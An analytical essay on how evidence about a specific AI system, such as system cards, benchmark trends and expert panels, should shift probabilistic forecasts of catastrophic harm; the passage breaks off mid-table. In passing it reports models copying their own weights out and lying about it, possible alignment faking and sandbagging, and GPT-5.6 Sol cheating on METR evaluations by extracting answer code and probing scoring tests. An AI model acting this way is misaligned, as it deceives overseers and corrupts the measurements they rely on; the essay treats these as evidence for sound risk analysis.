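# Which evidence about a specific AI system should change forecasts of the harm it causes

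## What a harm forecast says, and how evidence changes it

A harm forecast is the probability that a harmful event of a specified kind and severity will happen within a specified period. People who study AI risk make these forecasts about AI as a whole and about specific systems. A specific system is one AI model together with its tools, its safeguards and the people who can use it. For a specific system, forecasters can usually draw on evidence beyond the general direction of the field. Developers test a model before release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Outside researchers run their own tests, and once the model is in use there are usage records and sometimes incident reports.

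Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a forthcoming model causes a mass-casualty event or a billion-dollar loss in its first year at 1%. The system card then reports that, in a staged test, the model copied its own files to an outside server and lied about it. Whether the forecast should rise to 1.1%, 3% or 30% depends on what exactly the 1% was a forecast of, and on how often a harmless model would do the same in that test.

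### Events that someone can check

A forecast of harm can be checked only if it names an event, a threshold of severity, a deadline and the part the system must have played. "This model is dangerous" specifies none of these. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, supplies some of these terms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, so sixty unconnected deaths over a year would not count.

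The probability in a harm forecast depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of 1% a year is a risk of about 3% over three years, even with no new evidence. Severity matters too, but most test scores leave it out. A forecaster who reads "harmful in 4% of cases" still doesn't know how serious the harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

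The wording most likely to mislead in a harm forecast is the wording about cause. A criminal group might use a chatbot to correct the English in its phishing emails and then shut down a hospital network, as it would have done without the chatbot. The model was involved in the attack but made no difference to it. As AI use spreads, nearly every attacker will have used some model for something, so a forecast of harm "involving AI" will move towards the rate of all such attacks. One forecaster can say 5% and another 0.5%, and both can be right if the first means involvement and the second means that the harm would not have happened without the system. SB 53 sets a standard between these two. As the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the statute excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks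 from information that was already publicly accessible.

Somebody must also be able to find out whether the forecast harm happened. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, developers must tell the EU's AI Office within two days if a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports could show whether a forecast was right, if the forecaster can see them. A usable question might be: in the twelve months after release, will a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, with a court or government inquiry finding that this model materially contributed to it?

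### Bayes' rule in odds form

The forecaster's 1% is a prior, the probability assigned before seeing a given piece of evidence. It should rest on a base rate (how often events of this kind have happened in comparable cases) and on capability trends (the fitted paths of AI ability over time). *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends starting with a prior based on rates from the domain, then refining it as incident data come in from the particular deployment.

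Evidence acts on the prior through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. "Dangerous" is shorthand here for a system that will in fact cause the stated event in the stated period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in its most convenient form, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

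new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of dangerous systems would copy their files out in the staged test, and 20% of harmless ones would. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%. The probability has nearly tripled, but the system is still very unlikely to be dangerous. From a prior of 10%, the same finding raises the probability to 25%. To get from 1% to even odds, a forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of 99.

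The arithmetic is easy, but the two percentages are hard to estimate. In medicine, as the encyclopedia explains, the ratio is a test's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, and clinics can measure both. Forecasters have no collection of AI models known to have caused catastrophes on which to try a test, so they have to imagine one world in which the system is dangerous and another in which it is harmless, and ask what the test would have shown in each. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* lists the ability to imagine being in both worlds as its first requirement. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, since testers can run the same scenario on older models that have been widely used without causing the event. Splitting the problem this way also means that two people with very different priors can still agree on the ratio.

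If safe and dangerous systems produce a finding equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast shouldn't change, even if the transcript is alarming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw out harmful output. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its success is no evidence of whether the tested model is safe. Most red-team tests report the attack success rate as their main result, without showing how often the same attack would succeed against safe models.

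The same question applies to reassuring findings. After Anthropic published its 2025 system card for Claude 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether the card would have looked much the same if the model were deceptive and misaligned. If so, its reassuring results were no evidence of safety. One of the card's co-authors replied that the team had also tested early snapshots of the model and similar past models, and that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point. In other words, the co-author claimed that a dangerous system would have had a low probability of producing clean results. This claim is plausible but hard for an outsider to check because, as the co-author conceded, the card left out many of the informal experiments behind the team's view.

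A forecaster can calculate the likelihood ratio when the hypotheses are precise enough. Kaur takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries with one that does so once in 2,000. A result with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 1% prior on the higher rate to 0.77%. One harmful answer has a ratio of 1.54, which would raise it to about 1.5%. Neither result changes the forecast much. If harmful answers are more common, with rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. A single harmful answer also lowers those odds, because a model with the higher rate should have given about five.

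People judge likelihood ratios of this size badly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question that began at fifty-fifty. Participants treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were, and they updated too little on strong ones. Overreaction changed to underreaction at a signal that is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The paper reports the same pattern in more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and in stock-index options. These studies didn't test forecasts of rare disasters from a low prior, so the change may happen at a different ratio for those forecasts. But many findings in a system card probably have ratios below 1.8, where readers tend to update too much.

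### Why the expected change is zero

Before anyone runs the staged test, the forecaster can calculate the chance of the bad result. It is 60% of the 1% of cases where the system is dangerous plus 20% of the other 99%, or 20.4%. The bad result would raise the forecast to 2.9%. The good result, with a ratio of 40/80, would lower it to 0.5%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, is 1%, exactly the starting figure.

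A forecaster who is sure that the next system card will raise their forecast should raise it now. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) argues that merely contemplating possible results adds no information, so it should not change the probabilities. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that a small chance of a large change in one direction must be balanced by a large chance of a small change in the other. Forecasts of rare harms should mostly follow this pattern, declining slightly for long periods and occasionally jumping.

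In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to people who became much more worried about AI with each new model, although they had fully expected the models to improve. Under the rule, someone whose forecast is 1% today should think it less than 50% likely that their forecast will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%, since a 10% chance of reaching 10% would account for the whole 1%. Carlsmith also notes that the direction of an update can be predictable even though the average update is zero. If a developer is 80% likely to release a system, and the chance of harm is 1.25% if it is released and zero otherwise, the forecast is 1%. The forecast will probably rise to 1.25%, but the 20% chance that it falls to zero balances that small rise.

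Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2021) turns the same idea into a test of forecasters. On average, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast should equal the uncertainty that the changes removed, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). A 1% forecast starts with 0.0099 of uncertainty, so its squared changes should add up to 0.0099 on average by the time the question closes. Going from 1% to 10% and back again adds 0.0162. This can happen once to a careful forecaster, but a forecaster who does it with every system card is reacting to noise.

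### The chain from capability to harm

Unlike the evidence discussed so far, which bore directly on whether the event will happen, real evidence usually bears on only one of four conditions the event requires. The system must be capable of the harmful task. It must also have the propensity, which is how often it does a harmful thing when it has the ability and the chance, including how often it helps when someone asks it to misuse its abilities. Somebody with bad intentions, or the system itself, must have access to the means of doing damage. Finally, the safeguards must fail.

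Regulators and developers now separate these links to some degree. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider propensities and what the Georgetown research centre CSET lists as "affordances", as well as capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company first identifies how a severe harm could come about in a given deployment and then judges the safeguards. It can rely on robustness, meaning that malicious users cannot get the capability out of the model, or on trust-based access, meaning that the people who receive the model are not going to use it that way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that the big developers' capability thresholds determine what the developer must do but do little to specify who may obtain the capability.

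An example with made-up numbers shows why a striking test result often moves a forecast less than expected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is capable of the harmful act. If it is capable, suppose there is a 20% chance that it would commit the act at least once in the year given the opportunity, a 50% chance that the opportunity arises, and a 20% chance that safeguards and outside defences then fail. Multiplying the four chances gives a forecast of 1%. A capability test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of "capable" raises the chance of capability from 50% to 75%, and the forecast from 1% to 1.5%. That adds half a percentage point, whereas the same ratio applied to the event itself added nearly two. If the forecaster had already been 95% sure of the capability, the forecast would have risen by less than a twentieth of its value. If the forecaster had put the chance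 of capability at only 5%, the forecast would have risen by a factor of 2.7.

The multiplication is a simplification. A more capable system may also be better at getting round its safeguards, so one test result can shift two links. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats capability, autonomy, external access and the weakness of safeguards as separate variables, but warns that they have no shared empirical scale and that different routes to disaster need different combinations of them. It assigns no probabilities. Models that turn test scores into chances of harm have to supply both the scale and the probabilities.

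| Kind of evidence | Link it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Capability | Whether the system would do the harmful thing in use, who can reach it, whether safeguards hold |
| Behavioural tests | Propensity; safeguards too, when testers attack the model's refusals | Whether conduct in a staged scenario carries over to real use |
| Usage data | Access, and propensity under ordinary conditions | Behaviour too rare to have appeared yet |
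| Incident reports | Several links at once, since each report shows how far along the chain events went | How often it happens, unless the number of runs or users is known |

It also matters which link a reassurance rests on. In the exchange about Claude 4, another co-author of the card said they personally believed that Claude Opus 4, the larger model in that release, was not hiding its abilities or faking good behaviour in training, since it lacked the capability to do so, whatever its propensity. That is a reasonable argument for one model, but it no longer holds once a more capable successor arrives. A forecaster who kept the same low estimate for the successor would be relying on a link that had changed.

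### One system or the whole class

The same co-author also said that the team had found many of the same alignment problems in earlier Anthropic models and other developers' models, where they had existed for a while. The problems therefore did little to distinguish Claude 4 from its peers, and readers who raised their forecast for Claude 4 alone, because its system card described them, made a mistake. Unless they had already assumed as much, they had learned that current models as a class behaved worse than they had thought. The same point applies to nearly every system card.

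Evidence about all current models and evidence about one model can change forecasts by very different amounts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that current models are a risky class, each with a 2% chance of causing the event, and a two-in-three chance that each has a 0.5% chance. The forecast for any one model is then 1%. A test finds the same bad behaviour in all of them, a result three times as probable if the class is risky. The probability that the class is risky rises to 60%, and the forecast for every model rises to 1.4%, including models whose developers have published nothing. If instead one model fails where its peers pass, and that pattern is three times as probable for a model that will cause the event as for one that won't, its forecast rises to 2.9% and the forecasts for the others barely change.

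If older models have had the same problem through long and heavy use and the stated harm has not followed, the problem is a weaker sign of that harm than it first seemed. This is less reassuring if the new model is more capable, because a problem that did no damage in a weak system may do a lot in a strong one.

Before treating a difference between two models' harm rates as real, a forecaster has to know that the testers used the same procedure on both. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on how the testers prompted the model, how they scored its answers, what threat they had in mind and how they sampled, as well as on the model itself. System cards from two developers may therefore report rates of 2% and 6% for identical models.

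## The starting number: base rates and capability trends

The 1% prior in the examples above was invented to illustrate the arithmetic. AI has almost no history of catastrophes from which to estimate a real prior, but forecasters can count comparable past cases or use a panel's judgement. They can then use the trend in AI capabilities to work out how much of the next model's strength is already reflected in that prior.

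### Choosing a reference class

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. If the event has never happened, its base rate is zero in every class, and using that as the forecast would treat the event as impossible. Forecasters usually avoid this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance as (events + 1) / (cases + 2). With no past events, the estimate depends only on how many cases the forecaster includes.

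Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a new frontier model will cause an event of the size that SB 53 describes, and no earlier model has caused one. The forecaster could start by counting every publicly available general-purpose language model. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, questioned 241 of them, from 33 developers, through a single commercial interface. With zero events in 241 cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/243, or 0.4%. But models from the same developer share much of their training and many of their safeguards, so the forecaster might count developers instead, which gives 1/35, or 2.9%. The forecaster might also count only models about as capable as the new one. If there are three of those, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%.

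None of the classes has a recorded event, yet the highest estimate is almost 50 times the lowest. The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of class. A common alternative formula, which adds half an event and one case, roughly halves each estimate.

The 20% is the least reliable estimate because it mostly reflects the formula. The rule gives 50% with no cases at all, and three harmless models lower that only to 20%. The 0.4% counts too many cases, since many of the 241 models are too weak, or have too few users, to have caused the event however badly they behaved. I would not use either extreme.

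It is more defensible to start from a wide reference class and adjust upwards where the new model is stronger or more widely used than the members of that class. For questions about conduct, such as how often a model deceives its users, the previous model's measured rate is a better baseline than any of these counts.

Forecasters can also start from the harm instead of the technology. Criminals committed fraud and broke into networks long before chatbots existed, so data on these harms go back further. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures in which losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The institute asked AI experts what the losses would be in 2031, and the median answers were $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These imply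 growth of about 14% and 22% a year. Forecasters who use these numbers are therefore assuming, perhaps correctly, that losses will grow more slowly than they recently did, even if AI progress is rapid.

Base rates are harder to estimate for rarer harms. In notes on events that kill a million people or more, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) suggested building a base rate from past catastrophes that would have surprised people at the time. They also worried that Bayesian reasoning breaks down when the right category is missing from the list of possibilities. This applies to AI because counts of past epidemics and cyberattacks give no estimate for a kind of harm that only a very capable model could cause. A forecaster has to set aside some probability for that kind of harm.

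### Borrowing a prior from a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in September on which AI models forecast a similar event.

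| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the catastrophe forecast as roughly five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is about 12 times the slow one. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so a single new model moves a forecast only part of the way between them. If these were the only two possibilities, the experts' 0.3% forecast for 2030 would imply about a 24% chance of rapid progress. A test result that doubled the odds of rapid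 progress would raise that chance to 39% and the catastrophe forecast to about 0.44%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on a general capability index, with no more than one from each model family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of the four, and the institute repeats the process weekly. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to 7.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who cites a figure should give its date, because the forecasts change. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times on 23 September, gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%; it had been 6% two weeks earlier.

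The experts' and AI models' forecasts differ by a factor of three for 2050 but by much less for 2030, which is the more relevant date for a system that a successor will replace within a year or two. AIRO's forecast for the first twelve months is only 0.01%. Dividing its 0.47% evenly over the years to the end of 2030 would give about 0.11% a year, ten times as much. Most of the forecast risk evidently comes from later and stronger systems, so a forecaster should not divide a long-range forecast evenly by the number of years.

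Forecasts vary far more with the severity of the event than with the panel making them. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, about 30 times their figure for the larger catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years if no new safety measures are taken, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

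Much of the gap between Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3% exists because a large financial loss alone can count as the event in the first estimate. Some of it also exists because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried respondents can pull upwards, whereas LEAP reports medians. For example, in the survey of 1,321 AI researchers that Kauk uses for comparison, the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

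All of these figures cover AI as a whole, so a forecaster has to estimate one system's share. LEAP's experts place a quarter of their 62% chance of the smaller event before 2031, which gives about 15%, or very roughly 3% a year for all AI systems together. If ten leading systems share that risk equally, each carries about 0.3% a year. If the most capable system carries half of it, that system's risk is about 1.6% a year. SB 53's damage threshold is a hundred times lower, so the estimates should be raised to match it. They should also be reduced somewhat because the risk is likely to be concentrated in later years. The estimates are roughly similar to the 0.4% and 2.9% from counting models and developers, but this is only mildly reassuring because both methods rest on rough assumptions.

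### How far to trust AI forecasters

AI forecasters have become good at ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison leaves out discussion and updating, which are essential to superforecasters' work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection matters here because a harm forecast has to change as evidence about a system comes in.

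AIRO's most useful output for this purpose is a conditional forecast. Its models predict the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then forecast catastrophe assuming the score turns out higher or lower than expected. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction raised the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which takes 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the forecasts are coherent, lower-than-expected scores must reduce the probability enough to balance this increase.

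The 1.42 may be unreliable. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog's author interviewed expected gradual improvement but still thought the models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute's benchmark results therefore do not show that AIRO's conditional forecasts are reliable.

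*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) tested updating directly. The study paired 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles, making 1,613 pairs. Each model gave a probability before and after seeing the news, and the researchers compared the difference with how far the human community's forecast moved over the same period. By that standard, the models often updated too little. This is weak evidence about AIRO, because the models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system. The human forecast is also an imperfect standard, since the community may itself have updated too much or too little.

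Agreement among AI models doesn't add much evidence either. The 241 models in Kauk's study gave a median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk argues that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A forecaster who used an expert survey as a prior and then updated on the models' answers would be counting much the same opinion twice. AIRO's models can search the web and may find LEAP's results, so their forecasts may not be independent of LEAP's either.

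### Only the departure from the trend is news

A forecast made in January for a model due in September should already assume that the model will be stronger than its predecessors. If it turns out exactly as strong as expected, its high score is no reason to raise the forecast. What matters is the departure from the prediction, measured against the usual size of such departures:

z = (score − predicted score) / spread

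The spread is the standard deviation of the prediction error. A z of 0 means the model performed as the trend predicted, and a z of 2 means it exceeded the prediction by twice the spread.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the change of pace to April 2024 and finds a rise of about 15 points a year.

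GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later. The trend predicts a score of about 165 for Astra at 14 points a year, and about 166 at 15 points a year. Epoch scored it at 167. Epoch's 90% intervals for individual models released in late 2024 and early 2025 are about 3 to 5 points wide, and extending the trend from each of those models gives predictions for Astra between 164 and 167. A spread of 2 points allows for error in both the scores and the predictions. With that spread, z is (167 − 165) / 2 = 1 for the slower trend and 0.5 for the faster one. If errors follow a bell curve, about one model in six would beat the trend by a z of 1 or more by chance. Someone who had expected no progress since GPT-5 would have calculated a z of 8.5 and overreacted.

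A forecaster has to convert z into a likelihood ratio before using it to change a harm forecast. If harmless systems score on the trend on average, and systems that will cause the event score one spread above it on average, with the same bell-shaped scatter, the likelihood ratio is e^(z − 0.5). A z of 1 gives a ratio of 1.65, which raises a 1% prior to about 1.6%. A z of 0.5 gives a ratio of exactly 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, and a score on the trend gives 0.61, which lowers the forecast slightly. The gap of one spread is only an illustration, but the conversion requires some such assumption.

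This model also provides a rough check on AIRO. The 75th percentile of a bell curve is a z of 0.67. A z that small can raise a low forecast by a factor of at most about 1.25, whatever gap the forecaster assumes between dangerous and harmless systems, but AIRO's factor is 1.42. Its models may rely on a differently shaped distribution, or they may overreact to a weak signal, as people do.

A forecaster must also compare a new system's score with the score that the prior already assumes. On 10 September, AIRO's models projected a top score of 176 in March 2027. That is a rise of 9 points from Astra's 167 in about six months, faster than Epoch's trend, which would give about 174. A forecaster who starts from AIRO's probabilities and then treats a score of 176 as a surprise would count the same progress twice.

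A large departure may also mean that the trend has changed. Before April 2024 the top score rose by about 8 points a year. Extending that line to August 2025 would have predicted a score about 9 points too low for GPT-5, a z of more than 4. Other developers' models had also risen above the old line, so the gap did not show that GPT-5 was uniquely dangerous. Forecasters should have raised the forecast for the whole class, along with the slope used for the next prediction.

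### When one ability leaves the trend

A general capability index can hide a jump in the one ability that matters for a given harm. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber ability separately, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend in those measurements. A forecaster who had relied on the earlier trend should have raised the capability estimate in a forecast of cyber harm, but the same results gave much less reason to raise a forecast of biological harm.

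Data from outside the laboratory show the same trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws autonomously, and its partners were already using it to find and fix them. The spike is good evidence of the model's ability, though other tools may have contributed. It is less clear what the spike implies about harm. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it, but attackers with the same ability would do damage, and organisations that are slow to install repairs remain exposed once a flaw is public.

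### Ten good scores are not ten pieces of evidence

System cards often list a dozen or more benchmark results, and a reader who treats each as a separate reason for concern will raise the forecast far too much. Psychologists have long known of the same problem in people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has.

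Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a set of scores. It found one large component, which Epoch interprets as general capability, and a much smaller one that was only borderline distinguishable from what random data produce. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but weak at vision and mathematics. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues had already used a handful of such components to predict how language models would perform on more complex tasks.

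A standard formula adjusts for the overlap between scores. If n scores all have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. For ten scores with a correlation of 0.68, that is 10/7.12, or 1.4. Suppose each score has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying all ten as if they were independent gives a ratio of 6.2, which would raise a 1% prior to about 6%. Allowing for the overlap gives a ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the same prior to 1.3%.

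The figure of 1.4 is probably too low for a forecaster who has already subtracted the trend. Epoch's correlations compare models of different ages, and newer models do better on nearly everything. Departures from the trend may be less correlated than the raw scores, so ten departures in the same direction could be worth more than 1.4 independent ones, though still much less than ten. A result that breaks the pattern, such as an unusually high cyber score from a model that is otherwise on trend, can be more informative than another high score that fits the pattern.

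### Where trends stop helping

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on their predictions for 2025. Most had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Epoch AI later compared the predictions with the outcomes. This comparison is a test of how well forecasters predict different things.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
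|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level from medium to high | 30% chance | It did |
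| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on mathematics and research tasks, and worse on questions more closely related to harm. Epoch suggests that some of them did not extrapolate the existing Cybench trend, and that some thought developers would be reluctant to publish high cyber scores. On biological and chemical risk, many did not expect a model to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. When a single event with a 30% forecast happens, it is weak evidence of bad judgement, since such events should happen three times in ten. The revenue forecasts are stronger evidence, because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year and even these forecasters, who expected rapid progress, predicted only about half the final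 figure.

None of the questions measured harm. OpenAI's risk levels measure what a model can do, and revenue measures how much people pay to use it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". It adds that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. A forecaster can check a capability trend against new scores every few months, but has no comparable series for catastrophes. As a partial remedy, Harford notes that smaller losses of money or life are observable and may reveal something about larger ones.

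Forecasters have also usually underestimated the capability trend itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have done so every year. Its example is the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. It also reports some experts' suggestion that this might be one large mistake rather than many separate ones, because AI capabilities are correlated. If so, ten failed predictions are weak evidence for the same reason that ten good scores are, because a general factor underlies them. Even so, the record justifies a wider spread around the predicted score, particularly on the high side.

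Some analysts would rather not start from a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, and that policymakers can use other tools for handling uncertainty. A forecaster can meet part of this objection by using a range of priors. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the 0.4% prior from counting models to 1.2%, and the 2.9% prior from counting developers to 8.1%. If a decision would be the same at 1.2% and 8.1%, the forecaster doesn't need to decide which reference class is right.

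## From a capability score to a chance of harm

To turn a test result into a probability of harm, forecasters need a risk model, which lists the steps that lead to the harm and gives an estimate for each. They then change the estimates for the steps that the tested ability makes easier. The resulting probability can't be more reliable than the score, and scores for frontier models are often much less reliable than the single number in a system card makes them appear.

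### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a system is capable of. They can write better prompts, allow more attempts, remove the model's trained refusals or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and work over many steps. If testers make little effort, the score shows only that the system can do at least that well.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. When Cybench's creators tested models, none solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute then used its own scaffold, and each of the five models it compared could solve at least 11 of the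 14 tasks that had taken up to 32 minutes. Both tests included GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold is the most likely reason for the difference, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Weak elicitation mostly makes reassuring results less informative. Suppose 90% of capable systems pass a test when the testers try hard and 40% pass when they don't, while 5% of incapable systems pass either way. A forecaster who initially gives a system a 50% chance of being capable should lower that to about 10% if it fails a thorough test, but only to 39% if it fails a casual one. A pass should raise the estimate to 95% after the thorough test and to 89%, nearly as high, after the casual one.

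A forecaster who reads that a model failed a dangerous-capability test should compare the testers' effort with the effort attackers could make after release. Attackers may have months, and better scaffolds may appear during that time. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

### One model, three time horizons

Even thorough testers can end up without a usable number. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI can keep running.

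GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

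The earlier formula for departures from the trend, e^(z − 0.5), shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose the trend had predicted 12 hours and the spread is one doubling, both invented figures. If x, the number of doublings by which the measured horizon exceeds the prediction, takes the place of z, and m is the standard deviation of the measurement error, also in doublings, the formula becomes:

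likelihood ratio = e^((x − 0.5) / (1 + m²))

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Likelihood ratio if the score were exact | New forecast from a 1% prior | Likelihood ratio allowing for error | New forecast from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 0.56 | 0.56% | 0.69 | 0.69% |
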